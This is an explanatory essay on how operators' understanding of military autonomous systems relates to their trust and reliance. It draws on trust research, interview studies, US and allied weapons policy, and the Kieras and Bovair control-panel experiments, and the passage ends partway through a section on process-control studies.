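# Mechanical Understanding and Trust in Military Autonomous Systems

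## What do mechanical understanding and trust mean for a military autonomous system?

A military autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out some of its actions without a human command for each one. Examples include aircraft that fly their own search patterns, air defence batteries that can pick and engage targets, and ground robots that find their own way down a road. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the machine in use, and is usually not the engineer who designed it, the technician who repairs it, the tester who measured its performance or the commander who sent it out. Armed forces often assume that an operator who knows how the machine works inside will trust it more. Whether they are right depends partly on what "knows how it works" and "trust" mean, and researchers use both expressions in several ways.

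We can illustrate all the definitions with an invented robot, a small tracked vehicle that drives itself along a route ahead of an army patrol. It carries a daylight camera, a laser rangefinder and a target-recognition aid, which is software that labels the vehicles in the camera picture as military or civilian. The aid measures how wide a vehicle looks in the picture, uses the laser's distance reading to calculate its real size, and compares its size and outline with a stored library. The operator, a soldier following some way behind with a tablet, sees each label as it appears. She can accept it or study the picture and decide for herself.

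### Kinds of knowledge about the robot

"Mechanical understanding" has no fixed definition in the research literature. The nearest established term comes from *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, in which Kieras and Bovair taught people to run a simple control panel. They used "mental model" to mean "how-it-works knowledge", or what the user knows about the device's internal mechanism. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) uses the term more broadly, for any understanding the user has of the system. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) summarises human-computer interaction research that distinguishes a functional model, which covers what a system is for and how to use it, from a structural model, which covers how and why it works. Bucciarelli, a scholar of engineering design, combines the two. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *active knowledge* (2023),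 he holds that because no single person comprehends everything in a telephone network, knowing how the telephone works means knowing how to do things with it.

The sense adopted here is close to the structural one. Mechanical understanding is knowledge of a system's parts, physical or software, and of how they produce its behaviour. An operator who has it could answer this question about the robot: if airborne dust makes the laser read too short a distance, will the aid take a tank for something larger or something smaller? The answer is smaller, because the aid works out size from apparent width and distance, and a vehicle that fills the same part of the picture from closer by must be a smaller vehicle. Nobody could work that out without knowing what the aid does with the laser reading. (If the designers had used a network trained on photographs in place of the library, even they might be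 unable to trace such a path, a property known as opacity.)

Behavioural understanding is knowing what the system does, under which conditions, and where it fails, whether or not one knows why. To test for it, one might ask how often the aid mislabels farm tractors at 600 metres in dust. That number comes from trials or long use, not from knowing the aid's parts.

Procedural knowledge is knowing the steps for operating the machine, such as which control stops the robot's self-driving and what the operator must do before she can steer by hand. A recruit who has drilled these steps can recall them at once but may know nothing else about the robot.

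An explanation of a single decision is narrower than any of these. It answers a question such as "Why did the aid label that particular lorry as military a minute ago?" *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports a working group's definition, under which a representation of some information explains a thing to a given group of people if a typical member of the group understands the thing after processing it. The group's example is a car's navigation system that takes the driver off the motorway and straight back on at the next junction because of a traffic message about an accident. The raw message log would explain the detour to an engineer, while an ordinary driver would need a symbol on the map or a line of text. For the robot's operator, "outline matched a military truck, distance 400 metres" might be enough. She could read hundreds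 of such lines and still be unable to say how the aid turns distance into size. An interface that shows her the machine's goals, reasoning or predictions during the task is a transparency display.

People can hold any one of these without the others. The technician who could rebuild the aid from spare parts may not know its error rate on tractors, and a sergeant who has worked with the robot for two years may know exactly when to ignore it but have a completely mistaken theory of why. That theory is still a mental model in the broad sense, which is the picture a person uses to explain and predict what a system does. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps its owner interpret the system, predict it, simulate it mentally and recognise its limits. A mental model can include mechanical knowledge, behavioural knowledge and errors.

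### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will do what is needed when something is at stake. This definition follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the most influential review of the subject. Earlier authors had defined trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. *Trust in automation* orders these using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the soldier believes that the aid has labelled most of today's vehicles correctly, so she trusts it, intends to accept its next label, and taps "accept".

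Reliance is the act of letting the system decide or act, and several things can separate it from trust. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators who rate their own skill highly and the machine poorly also tend to keep manual control. Danger can also determine the choice, with trust having little influence. Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, point out that a soldier might always send a robot to deal with a bomb, however good he thinks he is at disarming bombs himself.

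In everyday speech, people in the armed forces blur the distinction between trust and reliance. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people connected with a British defence and security organisation, including pilots, engineers and analysts. One, a designer of autonomous submarines, defined trust as "the ability to be hands off", which describes reliance. An analyst was more precise, explaining that a person can say she does not trust a system and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy.

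Explaining her remark requires the third term, trustworthiness, which is the machine's actual fitness to be relied on for a given task in given conditions. Usage of this term also varies, and *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that the literature on autonomous systems has no unified definition of it. The task and conditions matter because the robot may be fit to drive itself along a road but unfit to label vehicles in a dust storm, whatever the operator thinks of it.

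When people's reliance on a system does not match its trustworthiness, the result is overreliance (relying on it when they should not) or underreliance (not relying on it when they should). Older studies call these misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

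### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability and ability. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the soldier with the tablet, performance is the aid's hit rate over the past month, process is its use of outlines and laser distances, and purpose is what its makers meant it to do, which was to pick out vehicles on open roads, not in crowded markets.

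Mechanical understanding mainly supports trust based on process, while behavioural understanding supports trust based on performance. A clear statement from the maker can support trust based on purpose, even in someone who has never seen the machine run. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of purpose-based trust, before they had any record of its performance. Lee and See conclude that trust grows from whatever information is available and does not pass through fixed stages.

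The bases of trust also affect one another. An operator can estimate a system's performance from its process, or guess at the process after watching the system perform. So mechanical understanding may raise or lower the hit rate she expects, even though it includes no information about hit rates. Lee and See write that an operator will tend to trust automation if she can understand its algorithms and they seem capable of achieving her goals in the current situation. Because of the second condition, a soldier who learns that the aid depends on a laser that can give false readings in dust has a good reason to trust it less on a dusty road. Lee and See also point out that the algorithms that perform best are sometimes very hard to understand, so in some circumstances designers might serve users better with a simpler, less capable machine.

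Trust can also be divided by the qualities people look for in whoever or whatever they trust. In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, the psychologists Malle and Ullman (2023) report that they expected to find two such qualities but found four. Participants rated whether each of 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", was closer to trusting that an agent can complete a task or to trusting that it will not put the person relying on it at risk. The ratings fell into four groups, which the psychologists named reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In a second study, participants sorted 32 trust words, many of them from the first study, into labelled bins and largely reproduced the groups, with agreement of 51% to 88% on the top words in each bin.

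Performance trust covers whether a system is reliable and capable, and moral trust covers whether it is sincere and ethical. A system is capable if it can tell a tank from a tractor, and reliable if it does so consistently. The moral qualities are harder to apply to a machine. An operator might call the system sincere if the confidence figure on her tablet matched its real accuracy, or she might think the word absurd for software. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire lets people answer "Does Not Fit" for that reason. The ethical facet still has a clear military use, because a weapon that reliably finds and strikes vehicles may take no account of the civilians beside them, as Wood (2026) notes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*.

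It is less certain how separately people judge the facets, because scores on them tend to rise and fall together and statistical analysis of the answers usually separates only the two broad kinds. A later version of the questionnaire has five facets. It adds benevolence and renames sincerity "transparent", meaning honest and candid. Defence writers often discuss only the performance side. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes trust as essentially a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish defined tasks. Mechanical understanding also bears most directly on the performance side, though an operator who knew that the software had no check for bystanders would know something about the ethical side too.

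### Measuring trust

Most studies measure trust by asking people about it. The most widely used questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed for the US Air Force and described in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. They wanted to base it on people's own notions of trust rather than researchers' theories. Seven graduate students of language and literature helped to sift a pool of words, and 120 people from a university then rated how closely 96 of the words related to trust or distrust. In a third study, participants judged the similarity of every pair among 30 of the words. The researchers turned the resulting clusters into 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", each rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

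The scale does respond to how well a system performs. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that had worked either well or badly. Trust scores were clearly higher after the good stories for all three systems, and the scores predicted whether people said they would use the system. But saying you would use a system in a story is different from tapping "accept" on a patrol, and Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) note in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that trust may not perfectly predict reliance.

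Another difficulty in testing whether understanding raises trust is that some trust questionnaires partly measure knowledge of the system. The twelfth statement on the Jian scale is "I am familiar with the system". If a training course moves a soldier's answer to it from 2 to 6, her average score rises by a third of a point, even if her opinion of the robot has not changed. A newer questionnaire by Körber, which the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces, includes "The system state was always clear to me" and "I already know similar systems". A study that reports only the total score on scales like these cannot separate knowledge from trust.

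A single total also hides whether someone both trusts and distrusts a system. Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, so they treated them as two ends of one line. McGrath and colleagues analysed answers to the finished questionnaire and found two factors, one for trust and one for distrust. A soldier who has confidence in a robot and is also wary of it may be showing good sense, but averaging her answers would make her look lukewarm.

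The alternative is to watch what people do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts trust measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological ones. For the robot, a behavioural measure could be the share of labels the operator accepts, or how long she studies the picture before accepting one, since people tend to check a machine less often when they trust it highly. Such records avoid the familiarity problem, but they measure reliance rather than trust itself. A soldier who accepts every label may trust the aid or may be too busy to look.

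### A worked example of calibration

An operator's trust is calibrated when it is high where the system performs well and low where it does not. A questionnaire score or an acceptance rate can't show this alone, because neither measures the system's performance. Lee and See add the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is high, a large drop in the aid's accuracy produces a large drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The soldier's trust is specific if she judges the robot's driving separately from its labels, and if her opinion of the labels changes when the wind picks up.

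A hypothetical example shows how much this helps. Suppose the aid labels 95% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 60% in dust, while the operator, working from the picture alone, labels 80% correctly in both. Half the vehicles appear in clear air and half in dust, and every mistake counts the same. The operator can follow any of four rules.

| Operator's rule | Correct in clear air | Correct in dust | Correct overall |
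|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the aid's label | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Never accept it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accept it only in clear air | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Accept it only in dust | 80% | 60% | 70% |

An operator who never relies on the aid does better than one who always does, so turning complete sceptics into complete believers would lower the patrol's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The operators in the last two rows both accept exactly half of the aid's labels, so they rely on it equally if reliance is measured by acceptances alone, but one is right 17.5 percentage points more often than the other. The gain comes from knowing when to rely on the aid, and more trust would not produce it.

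The result also holds when clear air and dust are not equally common. If a share *d* of the vehicles appears in dust, always relying gives 95 − 35*d* per cent and relying only in clear air gives 95 − 15*d*. Always relying beats never relying when dust accounts for less than about 43% of cases, but the selective rule beats both at any mixture. She also doesn't need to judge the weather perfectly. With an even split, she still gets 84% right if she mistakes dust for clear air, or clear air for dust, one time in five. Real missions are harsher in one respect, because labelling a family car as military and overlooking a tank are very different mistakes.

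This is why Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and why Ososky and colleagues, writing about soldiers and ground robots, argue for calibrating trust rather than maximising it. The example also begins to show what the operator has to know. To follow the best rule, she needs the two accuracy figures and her own. These are behavioural knowledge, and she could use them without knowing about the laser. But if the testers never ran the robot in fog, she has no figure for those conditions. A soldier who knows that particles in the air can make the laser read short has at least a reason to expect the same trouble in fog.

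## Who assumes that understanding produces trust, and what is the argument?

Soldiers, engineers, research sponsors and officials who write weapons rules have all linked an operator's understanding of a machine to her trust in it or use of it. Some expect understanding to produce more trust, while others expect it to produce better-placed trust. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires understanding but not trust.

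### Military personnel

One of the ten people in Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's British defence interviews stated the assumption most plainly, saying that the more you know about how a system works, "the more confidence and trust you'll have in it", and the more you will trust yourself to use it. Another thought that people with a technical background would understand what a system was doing and why, and so would know when to intervene and when to leave it alone. A third said he loses trust when something unexpected happens and he can't work out the cause, because he doesn't know whether it will happen again.

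The researchers sorted what they heard into three levels of trust. Absolute trust is unquestioning. Interactional trust is conditional and rises or falls as a person works with the system. Self-based trust depends on the person's own skill and control, including the ability to take over if the machine fails. Less senior people, mostly in land forces, leaned towards absolute trust, while pilots leaned towards self-based trust. People in technical, security and intelligence jobs tended to fall between the two.

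The knowledge a person needs differs at each level. Someone who trusts a system "because I'm told to", as one interviewee put it, needs no knowledge of its workings. Someone who builds trust through use needs a record of what the system has done. A pilot who expects to take over needs to know how the machine fails, and one interviewee asked how the system would communicate a failure and whether its performance would decline gradually. Most of that is behavioural understanding, though knowing the parts might help a pilot gain it.

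One engineer's account counts against the idea that people who know how a system works will trust it the right amount. He works with underwater vehicles and knows how they are programmed. Yet when he puts one in the water, "some kind of instinct takes over" and he treats it like a sheepdog, expecting a basic intuition that he knows it lacks. He has to keep correcting himself. His trust does not come from his knowledge, which gives him reasons to be more careful, so his case does not show that understanding produces trust, even though he has a great deal of both.

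These interviews are good evidence that people in defence hold this belief, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard list the effect of technical knowledge on trust among their research questions, but they did not teach anyone about a system and measure trust before and after. Their recommendation that developers build confidence by making systems explain themselves therefore rests largely on interviewees' opinions. One interviewee also said that soldiers generally have minimal technical understanding of new autonomous systems and can often operate them without knowing how they work. If so, the people whose trust is in question mostly have procedural knowledge, and few of them could report from experience how mechanical understanding affects trust.

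A larger American study reached a similar-sounding conclusion. Psychologists and engineers in Alabama, working with the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed 47 active-duty military students, mostly with open-ended questions, and coded the transcripts. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*, transparency mattered more to accepting and adopting a system than usefulness or ease of use. Lisa Matsuyama, the lead author, said that once operators understand a system and why they are using it, their view of how useful and easy to use it is can shift dramatically, depending on what information they receive.

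Matsuyama's explanation is about acceptance, which is closer to willingness to use a system than to trust. She also doesn't specify which way the shift goes. She stresses understanding a system's capabilities and the need for it, which would support trust based on performance and purpose. An interviewee could want to understand both without being interested in the algorithms. The team found no significant differences between the branches of the military, and Matsuyama took this to mean that the branches agree. But with only 47 people divided among them, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

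Mechanical understanding comes up more directly in a survey by Sonalysts, a US contractor. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, asked twelve of the company's staff, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. The most common answer was understanding the agent's decision logic, but only three people gave it. Two mentioned transparent data, one mentioned explanations, and one mentioned knowing how the developers had trained the agent. Two mentioned a history of good performance, and two mentioned the agent's ability to signal that a problem was beyond it. Respondents said that erratic behaviour and surprise, among other things, would damage their trust.

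The survey was meant to help design a test environment for human-AI teams, and its respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents. Five said they used no autonomous systems, and others named things like car navigation and computer games. Their answers describe what they imagine would make them trust a system. This is useful to a designer who wants a system to make a good first impression, but people can be wrong about what leads them to trust something.

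### Research programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, built a large programme on a more careful version of the idea. It announced Explainable AI in 2016 to help users understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage AI systems. The word "appropriately" means that the goal was to calibrate users' trust. According to CSET, the programme combined work on machine-learning techniques that produce more explainable models, interfaces that convey the explanations, and the psychology of effective explanations.

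*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) also reproduces DARPA's list of questions it expected users to have, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The first calls for an explanation of a single decision, the second for behavioural understanding, and the last for procedural knowledge. An operator could get good answers to all of these questions and still be unable to describe the system's parts. The programme's aim was therefore broader than teaching operators how AI works, although people often cite it as support for doing so. Mechanical understanding was at most one way to reach that aim.

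CSET's brief reports a stronger form of the assumption, an apparent consensus that people must understand how AI systems work, and why they reach their conclusions, in order to calibrate their trust and use the systems effectively. Understanding is a requirement here, whereas DARPA's aim presents it as helpful. The brief also observes that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most tried instead to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency and reliability. Designers who take this approach can turn a belief about operators into an engineering requirement before anyone has tested it on operators.

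Krause, reviewing British defence policy, treats opacity as one obstacle to building trust, alongside biased training data and doubts about the organisation behind a system. He also reports that trust in such systems is underdeveloped among the armed forces, but notes that there is little research on the subject. CSET is less sure how opacity affects trust. People may hesitate to trust a machine they can't follow, but its sophistication may also make them trust it too much. If opacity can inflate trust, teaching operators how a system works might make them more wary of it.

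### Rules

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the official text that applies most directly to operators. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the patrol robot with the target-recognition aid unless the army fitted the robot with a weapon.

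The directive requires the military services to set up training and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that "operators and commanders understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". This understanding has to hold in realistic conditions, including when an adversary interferes. Knowing a system's capabilities and limitations is behavioural understanding. The directive does not define "functioning", which could mean how the parts produce the behaviour or just what the system does when running. A course that taught operators where a weapon works and where it fails, but nothing about its software, would arguably comply.

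Before some weapons are fielded, three senior officials must also verify that adequate training is available and that operators and commanders use it to understand the same three things. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that engage equipment rather than people to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The services must still provide training for the exempt systems.

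The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's February 2020 ethical principles for AI. The "traceable" principle requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", how it is built and how to operate it. This is the closest American policy comes to requiring mechanical understanding. But the principle doesn't specify which staff are relevant or how much understanding is appropriate, and CSET reads it as applying to the department's technical experts. On that reading, an operator could know nothing about the technology as long as an engineer or tester elsewhere understood it.

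The 2023 text requires that the relevant staff be able to see into a weapon's technology and data, audit them and explain them, to a degree suited to the consequences of a mistake. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this clause was new and connects it with the rise of deep learning, whose networks often have problems with transparency. The rule for interfaces changed less. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already required an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The newer version adds an example: the interface could show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. An operator can use this information without knowing how the system carries out its actions.

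The directive does not require operators to trust a weapon, though it comes close when it calls for testing, training, doctrine and tactics that together give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated. That confidence has to come from evidence about the weapon, regardless of the operator's attitude to it. The directive's stated reason for training operators is to enable them to exercise judgement over the use of force, and judgement includes deciding not to use the weapon. An operator who thoroughly understood a system's limitations and therefore trusted it very little would meet the directive's standard.

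*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the directive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the qualities the memorandum seeks in fielded systems: they should be robust, steerable and controllable, and preserve clear lines of accountability. Operators' understanding is not on that list, although operators would presumably need some to steer or control a system. The rewrite was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

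Congress has been drafting its own requirements. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and to keep records of target selection data and logic. It would also have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills. The House committee's draft is sparser and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's provisions. Records of targeting logic would help investigators after a strike, but they would teach operators something beforehand only if they were used in training.

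Other governments have made understanding a principle. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI include one on explainability and traceability. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles include one on understanding, and its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, puts those principles into practice. The guiding principles that states adopted in 2019 at the UN talks on autonomous weapons are more general. They keep people responsible for decisions to use such weapons but set no standard for what an operator has to know.

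### The argument

The interviews and the research programmes rest on an argument with three premises: an operator who knows how a system works can predict what it will do, being able to predict it makes her trust it, and if she trusts it, she will use it properly. If all three are true, armed forces that want their systems used properly should teach operators how they work.

The first premise is plausible in the right circumstances. The soldier who knows what the aid does with its laser readings can predict that it will underestimate a tank's size in dust. On patrol, however, she has to notice the dust, remember how the aid uses the laser and work out the consequence before she has to act on the aid's label. She may fail to do this even if she has the knowledge, like the engineer with the underwater vehicles, whose instincts override what he knows. A gap in her knowledge can also mislead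 her. If the designers had added a filter that discards readings affected by dust and she didn't know about it, her prediction would be wrong even though her reasoning was sound.

An operator can also predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. One of the British interviewees gains trust in a vehicle when it responds identically each time he gives the same command in the same kind of environment, and loses trust when its behaviour varies even slightly. CSET describes a soldier driving one truck in a convoy in which other trucks drive themselves. He needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle, and the brief suggests letting operators ask it "what if" questions and get answers in their own language. He could then predict the truck's behaviour without learning how its software plans a route.

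The premise that prediction produces trust conflates predicting what a system will do with predicting that it will do well. Only a prediction of success gives an operator a reason to trust the system. If she is certain that the aid will mislabel tanks in dust, she can predict its behaviour but should not accept its labels there. The interviewees who said that surprises damage their trust are probably right about themselves, but it does not follow that a system that never surprises them deserves their trust.

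One of the British interviewees wanted to move users away from expecting to predict exactly how a system will behave all the time, and towards trusting that it will achieve its outcome and understanding why when it doesn't. For example, the operator of a robot that finds its own way round obstacles may not know whether it will pass a fallen tree on the left or the right, but may still have good grounds for expecting it at the crossroads in ten minutes. For a weapon, predicting only the outcome could leave out something vital, because it also matters what the weapon hits on the way.

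The last premise, that trust leads to proper use, is false as stated. Trust can lead to overreliance, as it did aboard the Royal Majesty, and reliance also depends on things like workload and danger. A more defensible version replaces "trust" with "calibrated trust" throughout the argument. Knowing how the system works helps the operator predict where it will do well and where it will do badly. She then trusts it in the first set of conditions and not in the second, and relies on it accordingly if nothing else interferes. This version implies that understanding will lower her trust in a weak system, or in a strong one under bad conditions.

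### Three conclusions and how to test them

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument: that understanding raises trust, that it calibrates trust, and that trust is unjustified without it. Evidence for one may not support the others.

The interviewee who said that knowing more brings more confidence was claiming that understanding raises trust. To test this, researchers could randomly assign operators to a lesson on how a system works or an equally long lesson on something irrelevant, such as the vehicle's service history, then have everyone use the same system and compare their trust in it. Random assignment matters because people who already like a machine may be more likely to study it. The questionnaire should leave out items about familiarity, because those scores would rise after any good lesson. The lesson should not include claims about the system's accuracy, or researchers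 could not tell whether operators had responded to those claims or to the explanation of how the system works. It would also help to test both a sound design and one with an obvious flaw. If trust rose equally for both, the lesson would be reassuring people whether or not the system was sound.

DARPA's aim and CSET's consensus concern calibration, which has to be measured differently. Researchers need to know how accurate the system is in each of several conditions, and then see whether operators' trust and reliance follow those differences more closely after the lesson. A change in average trust or reliance doesn't show this. Suppose the aid has the same accuracies as in the patrol example, and an untrained soldier accepts 70% of its labels in both clear air and dust. After a lesson on the laser, she accepts 90% in clear air and 30% in dust. If half the vehicles again appear in each condition,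 her overall acceptance rate falls from 70% to 60%. But if she does not otherwise distinguish right labels from wrong ones, the share of vehicles she gets right rises from about 78% to about 84%. A researcher who recorded only her overall acceptance rate would wrongly conclude that the lesson had backfired.

Such an experiment would also need a group that learned only the accuracy figures for clear air and dust. If this group did as well as the soldiers who had learned about the laser, the improvement would show the value of behavioural understanding, which the mechanical lesson would have taught more slowly. The fairest test of mechanical understanding would then be a condition that neither group had been told about, such as fog.

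The claim that trust is unjustified without understanding is different in kind, because it concerns what an operator is entitled to think. Measuring her trust in a system won't show whether she has good reasons for it, and neither will the system's performance on one occasion, since she could simply be lucky or unlucky. A clear case of justified trust without understanding would refute the claim. One possible case is an operator who relies on a system because competent testers have tried it many times in the conditions she now faces. Someone who accepts that case could still make the weaker claim that somebody in the organisation must understand the system even if the operator does not, which is close to how CSET reads the "traceable" principle.

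Experiments can still help here. If test records predicted field performance well, operators would have good reason to trust systems they could not explain. The case for requiring understanding would be much stronger if systems with excellent records often failed in untested conditions and people who knew how the systems worked could have foreseen those failures. It would also matter whether those people could warn the operator in time or whether she needed the knowledge herself.

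## Does knowing how a device works help people operate and predict it?

The argument's first premise is that an operator who knows how a system works can predict what it will do. Psychologists have tested something close to this for decades, usually by explaining a device to some people and not to others, then comparing how well the two groups operate it. Some studies found a large benefit and others found none. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the explanation contained and how people had to use it.

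### The phaser panel

The clearest positive result comes from Kieras and Bovair's control-panel study, funded by the US Office of Naval Research and published as a report in 1983 and a shorter paper in 1984. The two psychologists started from two strong but conflicting intuitions. Knowing how a machine works should greatly help people operate it, yet almost anyone can make a telephone call, though very few people know how the network connects it.

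The experiment used a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Participants had to make the last light flash. Half of the 40 participants first studied a block diagram and a story in which the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. In the story, power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into two stores, the main and secondary accumulators. The selector connected either accumulator to the phaser bank, and each accumulator had its own firing button. The lights showed whether the ship's power was on, whether the booster and the main accumulator were working, and whether the phasers were firing, but there was no light for the secondary accumulator.

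This group had to answer every question in a quiz on the diagram correctly before continuing. The other 20 people, the rote group, received no explanation. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for a working device and eight for various faults, and practised each one until they got it right three times in a row.

Learning the diagram took 19 minutes on average. The diagram group then needed 194 seconds to learn each procedure, 28% less than the rote group's 270. Over three tests, the last a week later, the diagram group used a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. The diagram group also carried out the procedures faster, typically by about 20%. But the lesson saved less than 13 minutes of training over the ten procedures, so it took more time than it saved. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions*,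 later described the time spent and the time saved as roughly equal, which overstates the saving, though he also pointed out that nobody had tried to make the lesson efficient.

One fault shows how the diagram group could use their knowledge. The energy booster has failed, and the command is to fire from the main accumulator. Firing is impossible, so the right response is to report the fault and shut down. Both groups learned a seven-step procedure for this, but four steps are enough.

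| Step | Procedure as taught | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn the power on | Turn the power on |
| 2 | Set the selector to the main accumulator | Type "E" to report a fault |
| 3 | Press the main firing button | Turn the power off |
| 4 | Type "E" to report a fault | Type "F" for finished |
| 5 | Return the selector to neutral | |
| 6 | Turn the power off | |
| 7 | Type "F" for finished | |

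If the booster's light is dark after the first step, a person who knows the diagram can tell that neither accumulator can fire the phasers, because all the power for both passes through the booster. They can stop there without trying the selector or the button. A week after training, the diagram group took this short cut in 72% of cases and the rote group in 32%. The two groups were about equally likely to reach the right outcome, so the diagram's benefit for this fault was efficiency. Some of the rote group had evidently noticed that a dark booster light meant failure, and this behavioural understanding worked just as well for them.

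The benefit was uneven, and training times differed reliably on only three of the ten procedures. The biggest gap was on the procedure for a fault in the secondary accumulator, where the remedy is to switch to the main one. The diagram makes this remedy obvious, and the diagram group learned the procedure in 137 seconds on average, compared with 380 seconds for the rote group.

The diagram should have helped with another fault but didn't. If the phaser bank is broken, the main accumulator's light stays on but the phasers do not fire. The diagram implies that the problem lies beyond the accumulator, so trying the other one is useless. About 80% of the diagram group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. They seem to have reduced the fault procedures to a habit of trying one accumulator and then the other. The diagram group made far fewer mistakes overall, but they gave up without pressing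 the firing button about three times as often as the rote group, because they wrongly concluded that the device could not work. A soldier who reasoned like this might give up on a robot that was still usable.

### Which part of the explanation helps

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the diagram helped because people could use it to work out the procedures, including any step they had forgotten. To test this, they gave the panel to ten new people, five with the diagram and five without. They taught these people no procedures and asked them to think aloud while they found out how to make the light flash.

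The five participants with the diagram succeeded after an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was seven. Four of the five in the rote group, who had no diagram, began with the secondary accumulator, which needs only five actions, but they took 26. When the experimenters introduced faults, the diagram group averaged 9.2 actions per fault on the first run and the rote group averaged 23.1. By their final runs, both groups needed about eight. The rote group improved through trial and error, on a panel where wrong guesses had no consequences.

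All five people without the diagram said at some point that the machine was unreliable, in remarks such as "It seems totally random", and three suspected the experimenter of playing tricks. The panel followed the same rules for everyone, but only two people in the diagram group called it unreliable. This hints that mechanical understanding can affect trust, but the groups were tiny and nobody measured trust.

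*A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) tested parts of the explanation separately. Some people learned how the controls connected to the internal parts, with or without the *Star Trek* story. Others learned the story and some invented physics, in which the phasers store energy in collapsing "energon rings", but nothing about the controls. A last group received no explanation. People who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions per situation, whether or not they had heard the story, and the others needed 21. People who had studied only the physics did somewhat better than people who had studied nothing (17.7 actions against 24.3). This difference was not statistically significant, but with five people in each of those two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

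These results support Kieras and Bovair's qualification of their own finding, that knowing how a device works helps only if people can infer the operating steps from that knowledge. The knowledge can be shallow and incomplete as long as they can make that inference. Participants needed to know only what feeds an accumulator, what it feeds and which button discharges it, not what happens inside it.

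Kieras later added that knowing how a device works helps only when inferring the steps is worth the effort. A telephone is so easy to learn by rote that understanding the exchange doesn't help. Many word-processor commands are either obvious, like the up arrow, or arbitrary programmer choices that nobody could predict from a theory of computing. By this reasoning, mechanical understanding should matter most when an operator faces a new device, a fault or an unfamiliar goal, or has partly forgotten a procedure.

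### Lessons in theory

Research on process control, the job of running a plant in which materials or energy flow continuously, is less encouraging. In *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983), people ran PLANT, a simulated production process, while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures. All four groups received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, one also learned principles (how the quantities in the plant affect one another over time), one also learned procedures, and one learned both and how they were related.

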